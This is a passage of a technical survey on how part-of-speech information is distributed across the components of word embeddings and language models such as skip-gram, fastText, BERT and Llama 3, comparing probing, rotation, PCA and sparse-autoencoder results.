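| Components used | Original axes | Random axes | One axis along the signal |
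|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 42 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The distances between words are the same in all three columns. The original axes give the slowest possible curve because each carries an equal share of the signal, and even axes chosen blindly give a faster one.

The same arithmetic applies to the plateau near 100 in the 2016 curve. If one direction points at random among 300 axes, its 100 largest components hold about 82% of its squared length. A single direction would therefore produce a curve that levels off roughly there, so the plateau doesn't show that part of speech fills a hundred dimensions. With several directions, the signal spreads more evenly over the axes and the curve should level off later.

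The spike in component 94 for both kinds of conjunction looks stranger if the axes are arbitrary. The largest component of a random direction among 300 axes is typically about 0.18 of the direction's length, or only 3% of its squared length, so a much higher spike would be unlikely. It could still be luck or a result of averaging over a few very frequent words, and only more training runs would show whether it is.

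### What can favour particular axes

A network can end up with special axes if its computation or its training treats each component separately. Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each component. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees, as above, gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The outputs have lengths 1 and 1.41, so rotating the vectors changes what the network computes.

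According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, there is reason to expect individually meaningful neurons in the parts of a language model that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The paper gives no such reason for the residual stream, the running vector for each word that every layer reads from and adds to. Skip-gram also has a nonlinearity, the sigmoid, but applies it to the dot product, which doesn't change when the word and context vectors are rotated together.

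Special axes need not be the same in every network. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), researchers randomly rotated a layer of a trained image classifier and retrained the layers after it. The retrained layers could not undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the earlier layers had never been trained, so the axes mattered a great deal within the network. But the neurons of two independently trained networks lined up no better than those of two untrained ones.

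The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights, can also break the symmetry. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 0.3). Gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 0.3) whatever the axes, while Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.91, 2.33) and Adam again steps along (1, 1), but this is (1.41, 0) in the original axes, a different direction from before. Word2vec and fastText use plain gradient descent. GloVe uses AdaGrad, which scales each coordinate much as Adam does, so the argument that the axes are arbitrary is weaker for GloVe.

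Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why a few coordinates of the residual stream take extremely large values in big models. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 of which took such values in a typical layer. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, each vector's coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution. The kurtosis was far above 3, and fell almost exactly to 3 when they rotated the vectors at random.

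They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The models learned just as well. When every layer had the same rotation, the extreme values appeared in the axes in which the layers compute, not in those of the stream. A transformer therefore doesn't need special axes to work, but its training produces them anyway. After ruling out rounding errors and a normalisation step, Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the extreme values to the Adam optimiser. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

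An axis can have extreme values without corresponding to any grammatical property, so these experiments show that some axes are special but not whether any of them encodes nouns. The special axes also may not match between models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers trained from different random starts. In a small model with 64 components, a reconstruction carried over directly from one model to another did worse than predicting the average, but after a single rotation it explained 96.5% to 98.7% of the variation. That rotation was at a distance of 10.8 to 11.25 from no rotation, compared with an expected 11.3 for a random one. This distance alone doesn't distinguish a random rotation from a reshuffling of the axes, since a random shuffle of 64 axes would be at a distance of about 11.2.

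### The control that nobody seems to have run

One control for an accuracy curve is to multiply every vector by a random rotation, rank the new components, retrain the probes and redraw the curve, repeating this with perhaps ten different rotations. If the original curve lies among the rotated ones, the axes have no special connection with part of speech, and the curve reflects only how the directions happen to be oriented relative to them. If the original rises faster, training has favoured axes that line up with grammar. If it rises more slowly, the signal is spread more evenly across the original axes than across random ones.

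No published study seems to have done this for part of speech. The closest is *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), in which de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues rotated the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. Their features included whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an invented word has the right ending, and how pleasant people find a word's meaning. For each feature, they found the axis that correlated best with it on training examples and measured the correlation on new ones. They did this before any rotation, after a random rotation, and after a rotation learned to make the match as good as possible.

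The original axes beat the random ones on average for all five sets of features, though only by 0.018 in correlation for grammatical sentences and by 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes each of the senses. The advantage appeared in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the set. The learned rotation did much better than the original axes in every model, and one rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks together did as well as a separate one for each. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". They also trained linear probes on the same features, and the weights were concentrated on fewer components in the original axes than after any random rotation.

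Training seems to produce most of this effect. In five sizes of the Pythia model, the original axes of two runs with different random starts matched each other better than rotated axes did. The gap was about 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and about 0.014 after 143,000 steps. If part of speech behaves like the other features, a curve on a language model's own axes should rise a little faster than one on random axes, and both should rise much more slowly than one on well-chosen directions.

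### How many directions could part of speech need?

Two points lie on a line and three in a plane, so the average vectors of K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions. Fourteen tags therefore need at most 13 directions if the averages are all that distinguishes them. The exact condition is that the vectors of every class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ. The log-odds of class i against class j for a vector x are then

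log [p(i | x) / p(j | x)] = (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the class averages. The squared terms in x are the same for both classes and cancel. The tag thus depends on x only through its weighted sums along the K − 1 directions Σ⁻¹(μᵢ − μ₁). A linear probe can't use more than K − 1 directions anyway. Under this condition, no probe of any kind gains from using more.

The bound fails without a shared covariance. Suppose nouns and verbs both average zero on each of 100 independent components, but with a standard deviation of 1 for nouns and 1.5 for verbs. The squared length is around 100 for a noun vector and 225 for a verb vector, so a cut-off between them classifies over 99% of words correctly. The best linear probe gets only about 55%, because the class averages are the same. Xue and colleagues found that each class varies most along directions partly specific to it, so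 real parts of speech don't share a covariance exactly. But linear and nonlinear probes are nearly equally accurate on ELMo, which suggests that differences in spread add little information beyond the class averages.

K − 1 is also only an upper limit on the number of directions needed. Twelve tags whose averages are evenly spaced around a circle need only two, because a linear probe can give each tag a weight vector that points at its own average. The averages must then be far from the centre. If each tag has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the circle needs a radius of about 6.4 for the probe to reach 90% accuracy. With more directions, the probe can reach the same accuracy with the averages closer together.

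Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured how many directions are needed in practice to predict a word's part of speech from its contextual vector. For each number d, they learned a projection of the vectors onto d directions together with a small neural network that predicts the tag from those d numbers. They kept the smallest d that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. With 45 English tags, for which K − 1 is 44, four to ten directions were enough in every layer of BERT and ELMo that they tried. Five directions gave 84% accuracy in BERT's first layer, and ten gave 85% in its last. Random tags, assigned word by word as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, needed 256 directions in ELMo and between 26 and 256 in BERT. The small numbers therefore reflect how these vectors encode grammar, not just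 general properties of the vectors. In the first layer, an untrained BERT needed 14 directions, compared with five for the trained one, and was still less accurate.

Five percentage points is a generous margin, and a linear probe with the same number of directions did slightly worse than the network. Even so, the result differs sharply from the one for individual axes. Hernandez and Andreas took a ten-direction probe and set BERT's components to zero one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. They had to keep more than half of the 768 components to stay within five points.

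Because the search is greedy, they present this as an upper limit. The comparison is also a little unfair to the axes, because the ten directions were learned for the task, while the probe was not retrained after components were removed. Random axes would also give a large number. For a single random direction, the largest half of the components hold about 93% of the squared length, and with ten directions fewer components can be dropped. Part-of-speech information can therefore lie in a few directions in BERT and still appear spread across many neurons.

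### Directions found without labels

Since the original axes are arbitrary, one way to compare embeddings is to rotate each to its principal components. In *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, Tomáš Musil did this with 512-component Czech vectors from word2vec and from three Czech–English translation systems. A probe with one hidden layer then classified 21,882 word forms into ten parts of speech. It was 95.0% accurate on word2vec and between 93.4% and 97.8% on the translation systems. Musil split the data by word form, so the probe could be trained on one form of a Czech word and tested on another, which may have inflated all the scores.

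Embeddings that predict part of speech with similar accuracy can arrange it differently. The best score came from the decoder of an older recurrent translation system, the half that writes Czech. Its first principal component separates adjectives from nouns, its second separates verbs from both, and its seventh tracks adverbs. In an encoder that reads Czech, the first component separates verbs from nouns. Word2vec's two largest components contain hardly any grammatical information. Nouns and verbs separate along the third to fifth components, where verbs also split into groups, with infinitives in one and modal verbs such as "must" in another. Musil suggests that the decoder represents part of speech more directly because it has to produce grammatical sentences.

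The rank of part of speech among the principal components indicates how much of the difference between words is grammatical, not how accurately a probe can read part of speech. The word2vec model used a window of 11 words, which probably pushed topic into its leading components. The same probe failed to learn part of speech at all from a fifth kind of embedding, taken from a network that judged whether film reviews were favourable. The strongest correlation between any of its principal components and a word class was 0.068, and its first component ran from insults to praise. Whether an embedding contains part of speech evidently depends on whether the training task made that information useful.

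Independent component analysis (ICA) is another way to choose axes without labels. It first uses PCA to make the components uncorrelated and equally variable, then rotates them to make each one as far from a normal distribution as possible. A mixture of many independent quantities tends to look normal, so values far from normal suggest that the quantities have been separated. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran it separately on fastText vectors for seven languages. They found axes that matched across languages, including ones for first names, ships, plants and meals. Principal components matched much less well.

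In a comparison of English fastText with BERT, the first five shared axes included one for verbs and one for numbers. The labels come from the words with the highest values on each axis, so a "verb" axis is one on which some verbs score highly. There was no test of how many verbs it misses. Most of the axes described are about topics, which agrees with the clustering result on the British National Corpus, where words grouped by meaning more than by grammar.

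### Directions learned from labels

Rothe and Schütze (2016), in *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces*, took pretrained 300-component word2vec vectors and learned a rotation Q that gathers certain kinds of information into a few chosen components. Because Q is a rotation, it leaves every distance in the full space unchanged. The method, introduced in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016), learns Q from pairs of words. It pushes words with different tags apart and pulls words with the same tag together in the components reserved for part of speech. Rothe and Schütze reserved other components in the same way for sentiment, concreteness and frequency.

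Rothe and Schütze write that a single number cannot represent part of speech. They tried using different numbers of components on a word puzzle, and eight worked best. The puzzle is to find a word with the meaning of one word and the part of speech of another. For example, given the pair "predict" and "prediction", the task is to find the noun that corresponds to "symbolize". The usual approach adds and subtracts whole vectors, but Rothe and Schütze replaced only the eight part-of-speech components and kept the other 292.

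| Word pairs | Whole vectors (%) | Part-of-speech components swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 35.7 and 6.6 | 59.7 and 50.5 |
| Adjective and noun | 30.8 and 27.4 | 53.9 and 43.9 |
| Adjective and verb | 20.6 and 3.1 | 32.2 and 24.8 |
| Adjective and adverb | 45.4 and 35.5 | 46.5 and 43.1 |
| All | 25.6 | 44.3 |

Each cell gives two figures, one for each direction of the puzzle. Swapping the eight components helps in every case, though barely in one direction between adjectives and adverbs.

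Rothe and Schütze also gave the eight components to an existing tagger as extra features. On words not seen in training, accuracy for emails was 62.6% without embeddings, 63.7% with all 300 components and 66.2% with the eight. For newsgroup posts it was 66.4%, 72.3% and 72.2%. Training with the eight took about 100 gigabytes of memory, compared with 500 for all 300. The eight components hold most of what the full vectors add to this tagger, but the tagger already had other features, so the test doesn't show what the eight can do alone. Rothe and Schütze also don't test whether the other 292 still reveal part of speech, and the information may well exist there too.

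The maps by Milička and colleagues use three dimensions for ten to twelve tags, fewer than the K − 1 bound of nine to eleven. Even a linear method can do this, as the circle of tags shows, and their network isn't limited to linear transformations. The maps show which classes are hard to separate in so few dimensions. In all five languages, numerals formed their own arm, alongside the arms for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words mostly clustered in the middle.

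Some of the blending closely follows the grammar of the language. Russian adjectives have a short form used only as a predicate, as in "the man is young", and only these adjectives overlapped with verbs. French possessive determiners blended with the adjectives. Finnish ordinal numerals were also grouped with the adjectives, away from the cardinals. However, the Finnish maps from the two halves of the vocabulary looked quite different, so the finer details of any one map should be treated with some caution. Milička and colleagues say only that the classifier does reasonably well, and give the accuracy figures in their online data.

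### A separate set of directions for each part of speech

All these methods look for directions along which the classes differ. Xue and colleagues instead look for directions along which words of the same class differ from one another. They fitted a separate PCA to their tagged 300-component vectors for verbs, nouns, proper nouns, adjectives, adverbs and the remaining words, weighting each word by its frequency. Then they cut each vector down to its first k components and tested whether similar words still had similar vectors.

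With k = 100 and a one-word window, the correlation with people's ratings of verb similarity was 0.339 when verbs had their own PCA, 0.289 with one PCA for all words, and 0.371 with the full vectors. For nouns, the figures were 0.431, 0.374 and 0.469. Some of the advantage of separate PCAs is due to the weighting. Without weighting, the advantage nearly vanished for nouns (0.412 against 0.406) but remained for verbs and adjectives. So verbs and adjectives seem to have their own preferred directions, but the evidence for nouns is weaker.

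The table shows how many directions account for 90% of the variation within each of the six classes, for a one-word window and three frequency bands.

| Occurrences in the corpus | Verbs | Nouns | Proper nouns | Adjectives | Adverbs | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 112 | 134 | 130 | 124 | too few words | 55 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 121 | 133 | 134 | 126 | 109 | 61 |
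| 1,000 to 10,000 | 179 | 182 | 187 | 180 | 172 | 140 |

Within each row, every class has the same number of sampled words, but that number differs between rows (305, 311 and 813), so only comparisons within a row are safe. The gap between nouns and verbs is 22 directions in the first row and 3 in the last. Xue and colleagues conclude that part of speech should determine which directions a compressed vector keeps, and frequency should determine how many.

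Rotating the embedding space changes none of these figures, because the principal components rotate with it. But the figures measure variation within a class, while Rothe and Schütze's directions separate one class from another.

Giving each part of speech its own directions can serve each one well but lose much of the information that connects them. Xue and colleagues tested whether verbs stay close to related nouns, such as "decide" and "decision", using a score that is 1 when the related noun always ranks first. The score fell from 0.479 for the uncut vectors to 0.401 with one PCA for all words and 0.245 with separate ones, both at k = 100. Without the frequency weighting, the two PCA scores were 0.428 and 0.395, so most of the extra loss came from combining separate PCAs with the weighting.

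## Is part of speech more concentrated in fastText or in BERT?

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) found that grammatical properties such as number and tense are concentrated in fewer components in fastText than in BERT, though much of the difference may be due to fastText's shorter vectors. Their comparison did not include part of speech. The evidence on nouns and verbs comes from other studies, which counted the components a probe needs in BERT, other language models from the same period and translation systems.

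### Ten components against thirty-five

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared 300-dimensional multilingual fastText vectors with the 768-dimensional last layer of multilingual BERT. Their Gaussian probe predicted one grammatical attribute at a time, such as number, case, gender, tense or person, for words from treebanks in 36 languages. Most attributes have two or three values, and Basque case has the most, with eleven.

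Accuracy is a poor yardstick for attributes that differ so much in how predictable they are. In the English test text, 7,266 of the 8,630 words marked for number are singular, so a probe that always answers "singular" is right 84% of the time. The main score was therefore normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a label that the vector removes:

NMI = [H(V) − H(V | h)] / H(V)

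H(V) is the entropy of the attribute's values. The probe's average loss in bits on held-out words is the estimate of H(V | h). For English number, H(V) is 0.63 bits. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 0.84 for every word also has an average loss of 0.63 bits, so its NMI is 0 despite its 84% accuracy. A probe with a loss of 0.44 bits has an NMI of 0.30, and a perfect probe has an NMI of 1.

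Averaged over all languages and attributes, the best two fastText components reached an NMI of 0.306, about twice that of the best two in BERT. FastText gained little after ten components, while BERT's NMI rose substantially from two to ten and again from ten to fifty, where the gap was only 0.053. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that an attribute takes roughly 10 components in fastText and 35 in BERT. These are estimates of where the curves flatten, not where they cross a fixed threshold.

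However, BERT was already ahead with two components in the Indic languages, Hindi and Urdu. With fifty components, it was ahead on animacy, gender and number.

FastText vectors have 300 components and BERT vectors have 768, and this difference alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose an attribute lies along a single direction that points at random relative to the axes, and the noise is independent and equally large on every component. The ten largest components of that direction would then hold about 21% of its squared length in fastText, and the same share would take about 26 components in BERT. The two largest would hold about 6% in fastText and 3% in BERT. When a few components separate the attribute's values only weakly, the information in them grows roughly in proportion to this share, so fastText would lead by about two to one at k = 2, as it did.

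This calculation doesn't prove that vector length explains the difference, because real components differ in how noisy they are. But 10 of fastText's 300 components is 3.3% and 35 of BERT's 768 is 4.6%, a much smaller contrast than 10 against 35.

The choice of layer may also have made part of speech look more dispersed in BERT. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) found that probes for phrase structure lose accuracy in the last layers of four language models. They attribute this to the training task's influence on those layers. Hernandez and Andreas found that five directions in BERT's first layer predicted part of speech about as well as ten in its last.

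FastText may have had an advantage because it gives a word the same vector in the training and test text, which helps a probe that memorises words. But memorisation can't explain fastText's lead at two components, where the Gaussian probe has only five parameters for each part of speech.

### One probe for every subset

The Gaussian probe raises another doubt, because it works badly when components don't follow a normal distribution. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced it with a linear probe that they train on many subsets of components at once. At each training step, the method draws a few random subsets C and sets all the other components to zero. It maximises

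Σ ( E[ log p(label, C | h) ] + H(q) )

where the sum runs over the training words, the average E is over subsets drawn from a distribution q, and H(q) is the entropy of q. The method learns q along with the probe. In the simpler version, each component has a weight w and enters the subset with probability w/(1 + w), independently of the others. The entropy term discourages q from settling on a single subset. The other version first draws the size of the subset, with every size equally likely, and then draws that many components.

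The resulting weights work fairly well for any subset, so a greedy search needs only one round of training. Stańczak and colleagues tested the method on multilingual BERT with 29 combinations of language and attribute, in six languages. Part of speech was again not one of the attributes. The table gives the average NMI over 100 random subsets of components of each size.

| Probe | 10 components | 50 | 100 | 250 | All 768 |
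|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable, fixed subset size | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −1,067 |

A negative NMI means that the probe's loss is larger than the entropy of the labels, so its probabilities are worse than using the overall frequency of each value. With all 768 components, the Gaussian probe still gets 87% of the words right, but it assigns far too much probability to its wrong answers. The ordinary linear probe does badly on small subsets because it was trained with every component present.

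The Gaussian probe's collapse matters less for the figure of 35 than one might think from the table. On components that a greedy search had picked, it did about as well as the new probe for small sets and fell far behind only as the sets grew. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also reported the best score of any subset so far, so a decline would not show in their results. Still, a probe that gets worse as components are added is an unreliable way to decide where BERT's curve flattens, and the 2022 experiments didn't include fastText.

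For six of the attributes, Stańczak and colleagues also retrained an ordinary probe on every random subset. It reached an NMI of 0.52 with 100 random components, 0.70 with 250 and 0.81 with all 768, so a random third of BERT's components gives about 86% of the full score. A few dozen well-chosen components can be enough to predict an attribute even when almost all the others also carry information about it.

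The number of values a category has also matters. For gender, the curves for Russian and Polish, which have three genders, rose more slowly than those for Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the information is more dispersed in Russian and Polish. The task may also just be harder in those languages, since separating three classes can require two directions instead of one.

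A companion study, *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), includes part of speech among its 14 grammatical categories. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues applied the simpler version of the probe to 43 languages, splitting the words by lemma. For each language and category, they listed the 50 most informative components in the last layer of each of three multilingual models. They counted how often two languages shared more components than chance would explain. Two random lists of 50 components out of 768 would share about three on average.

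| Category | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (861 language pairs) | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Number (666 pairs) | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Case (300 pairs) | 10% | 18% | 17% |

The table gives the share of language pairs with a significant overlap. XLM-R is newer than multilingual BERT and was trained on more text. The paper concludes that larger models tend to share fewer neurons between languages, but they share more for number and many more for part of speech.

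These figures show that in multilingual BERT, the components that best predict part of speech in one language are mostly not the ones that best predict it in another. Redundancy among the components could explain this, as it could for the Gaussian lists that rarely matched across languages. Because every list has 50 components, the figures don't show how many are needed to predict part of speech.

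### English tags in four language models

Durrani and colleagues measured part of speech with the 44 tags of the Penn Treebank in four models from 2018 and 2019. They joined the vectors from all of a model's layers end to end, which gives 9,984 neurons for BERT (13 layers of 768). XLNet is the same size but learned by predicting words in varying orders. ELMo is a recurrent network with three layers of 1,024, and T-ELMo is a transformer version of it with seven layers of the same width. For each model, Durrani and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the neurons, ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, and set all but a fifth of them to zero without retraining the probe.

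| Neurons kept | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.0% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Top 20% | 90.2% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 83.0% |
| Random 20% | 28.5% | 58.2% | 48.4% | 30.8% |
| Bottom 20% | 16.9% | 44.6% | 21.1% | 15.6% |

The gap is so wide largely because nobody retrained the probe, as in the similar test by Dalvi and colleagues. A random fifth of BERT is about 2,000 neurons, and Fan and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.92 with only 100 random neurons when they retrained the probe.

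With retraining, Durrani and colleagues needed far fewer neurons to come within half a percentage point of the full probe.

| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the full model | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Neurons needed | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Accuracy with those neurons | 95.9% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Selectivity with all neurons | 14.5 | 23.5 | 22.7 | 19.8 |
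| Selectivity with the selected ones | 31.7 | 31.8 | 37.3 | 38.5 |

In BERT, 4% of the neurons predict part of speech nearly as well as the whole model. With retraining, 400 neurons do much better than 2,000 without it. The number of neurons needed is about the same for ELMo as for models more than three times its size.

In BERT, selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real tags and on random ones, more than doubles when the probe uses only the 400 selected neurons. Durrani and colleagues take this as evidence that those neurons reflect grammar and not memorised words. But part of the rise must come from the probe having fewer weights. With 44 tags, the full probe has about 439,000 weights and the small one 17,600, and accuracy on random tags falls from about 82% to 64%. Hewitt and Liang also saw selectivity rise when they limited a probe to ten directions. To tell whether the ranking of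 neurons contributes to the rise, one would need the selectivity of 400 random neurons for comparison.

The count also depends heavily on how much loss one accepts. With a margin of two points instead of half a point, BERT needs 250 neurons and ELMo 153.

Part of speech was one of the more concentrated properties tested. Chunking, which marks where phrases begin and end, needed 1,000 BERT neurons despite having only 22 labels. Supertagging, which gives each word a detailed description of its role in the sentence, needed 1,500 for 1,272 labels. Chunking depends more on the surrounding words than part of speech does, because the word alone often determines its part of speech.

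Arps and colleagues report that the choice of neurons mattered even less for chunking in RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. About 20–30% of the neurons were enough to match the full model, and it made little difference whether they came from the top of the ranking, the bottom or a random draw. They conclude that syntax is heavily distributed across neurons. However, a fifth of such a model is around 2,000 neurons, which is a lot for any probe, so differences between rankings may show up only in much smaller sets.

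The selected part-of-speech neurons came from every layer of BERT and ELMo, but mainly from the lower layers of XLNet and T-ELMo. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a specific task, can change how this information is distributed. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) uses the same method to rank neurons before and after fine-tuning. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the least important 5% of neurons predicted part of speech much worse after fine-tuning, so the information had become less distributed. BERT didn't show the same drop.

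### Verbs, interjections and full stops

The number of neurons used varies widely between tags. In Durrani and colleagues' rankings, verbs drew on many neurons and interjections on few. The word "to", which has its own tag in the Penn Treebank, needed fewer neurons than plural proper nouns. XLNet used about as many neurons in total as the other models but fewer per tag, because its neurons tended to serve one tag rather than several.

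Dalvi and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in recurrent translation models. They counted the neurons that make up the top 25% of the probe's total weight for each tag. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, while the full stop, English question adverbs such as "where" and German postpositions each needed fewer than ten. A few individual neurons responded to grammatical features in a clear way. One took high positive values on English verbs in the third person singular present, such as "supports", and strongly negative values on past forms such as "misappropriated". Another responded to German articles.

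A class with few members is easy to recognise by its individual words. The tag for "to" covers a single word, so a neuron that detects that word detects the tag perfectly without representing a grammatical category. Interjections are rare in newspaper text, so their tag adds little to the probe's loss, and the penalties on the weights can remove most of its neurons without increasing the loss much. Neither explanation requires the model to store closed classes in dedicated neurons and open classes diffusely, though the spike at component 94 for conjunctions in skip-gram suggests that some function words do have their own axis.

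Dalvi and colleagues also reported a baseline that most such studies leave out, the accuracy of giving every word its most common tag.

| Model and language | Most common tag | All neurons | Top 10%, retrained | Top 20%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English | 91.6% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| Translation, French | 92.8% | 93.2% | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| Translation, German | 89.3% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
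| Language model, English | 91.6% | 92.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |

In English and French, even a fifth of the neurons did worse than a lookup table. The probe can "regain" most of the full accuracy from a small set, as the paper puts it, because most of that accuracy needs nothing beyond the word's identity. The two points that separate the full English probe from the baseline take many more neurons. (Automatic taggers supplied the labels, so some of the remaining errors may belong to the taggers.)

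Information appeared more concentrated in the language models than in the translation models. Averaged over part of speech and the other properties, the top tenth of the neurons scored 25.5 points higher than the bottom tenth in the language models and 12.8 points higher in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues suspect that translation spreads information more widely, but point out that their language model processed text in one direction while the translation model processed it in both.

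### Why 400 was few and 100 was many

Kutuzov and colleagues described part-of-speech information as distributed because it seemed to take up about 100 of 300 components. Later researchers described 35 of 768 components, and 400 of 9,984, as small sets.

| Study | Labels | Components | Share of the vector | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutuzov and colleagues, skip-gram | More than a dozen tags | About 100 of 300 | 33% | Training accuracy levels off |
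| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, fastText | One attribute | About 10 of 300 | 3% | Held-out NMI levels off |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, BERT's last layer | One attribute | About 35 of 768 | 5% | Held-out NMI levels off |
| Durrani and colleagues, all BERT layers | 44 tags | 400 of 9,984 | 4% | Within 0.5 points of the full probe |

The share is the least informative column because repeated information lowers it. If a probe needs 100 of an embedding's 300 components, it would still need only 100 after thirteen copies of the embedding were joined, but that would now be 100 of 3,900, or 2.6%. The embedding would look more concentrated even though its content hadn't changed. BERT's layers aren't copies, but each one adds to the output of the one before, so neighbouring layers have a lot in common. In a single layer of 768 neurons, 400 would be more than half.

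The label sets differ at least as much. A linear probe needs at most one direction to tell singular from plural, but it can use up to 15 directions for 16 part-of-speech tags and 43 for 44. Dividing the number of components by this maximum gives about nine components per direction for BERT (400 components, 44 tags) and about seven for skip-gram (100 components, 16 tags). For an attribute with two or three values, the same division gives 5 to 10 in fastText and 18 to 35 in BERT. This correction is rough because the number of components may not grow in proportion to the number of directions. But it puts the "distributed" skip-gram result in the same range as the results that later papers called focused.

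The thresholds and baselines shift the comparison in different directions. Measuring accuracy on training data makes skip-gram's plateau come too late, while BERT's half-point margin is strict, which raises the number of neurons needed. A lookup table is about 92% accurate on English newspaper text. The 250-neuron probe, at 93.7%, closes less than half of the gap between that baseline and the full probe, and the next 150 neurons close most of the rest. Of these measures, only Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' NMI has the majority-class baseline built in.

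More recent work supports the rough size of these counts but weakens the case for drawing conclusions from them. In 2025, Karwa and Singh reported counts for definiteness and factuality in BERT that were both below the earlier average of 35. In 2026, de Varda and colleagues found that language models' own axes were only slightly better than random ones. If the same holds for part of speech, the number of components a probe needs depends largely on how many axes the vector has and how its few informative directions happen to line up with them. A longer vector will then look more dispersed even when it stores part of speech in the same way.

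## Where does part of speech sit inside a large language model?

In the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3, each part of speech corresponds to a group of 4 to 82 units out of 131,072. These units belong to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers turned to such networks because a language model seems to represent more properties of text than it has neurons, which makes single neurons hard to interpret.

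### More features than neurons

In research on large models, a "feature" is a property of the text that a person would recognise, such as "this word is a verb" or "this passage is in French". There are a great many features; *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and can probably recognise the names of more people than that.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another, so the directions of any further features must overlap with others. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the resulting interference, in which an active feature makes the features that overlap with it slightly active too.

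A construction in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* shows how overlapping directions can work without any loss. Adapted to grammar, it stores five tags in two components. The directions for noun, verb, adjective, adverb and pronoun point, in that order, to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Each has a length of about 1.20, and a noun's vector is the noun direction itself. To score a vector for a tag, we take its dot product with the tag's direction, subtract 0.447 and replace any negative result with zero. The noun vector scores 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 for noun and 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 for its neighbours, verb and pronoun. It also scores 0 for adjective and adverb, because those dot products are negative. The scores identify all five tags exactly, although neither component is reserved for a single tag.

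This depends on a word having only one tag at a time. Suppose instead that the first direction means "plural" and the third means "about food", so the vector for "soups" is the sum of the two. Those directions both score 0 even though "soups" has both properties, and the second direction scores 0.447 for a property it lacks.

Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, and the paper found it for 21 compound terms such as "social security". Individual neurons in early layers almost perfectly distinguished "social security" from phrases containing only one of the two words, but they were polysemantic, meaning they also fired on many unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons' values separated "social security" from nearly everything else in the text. Part-of-speech tags exclude one another just as word pairs do, so they should interfere little with one another,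 but every tag occurs alongside many topics and contexts.

### Neurons for verbs

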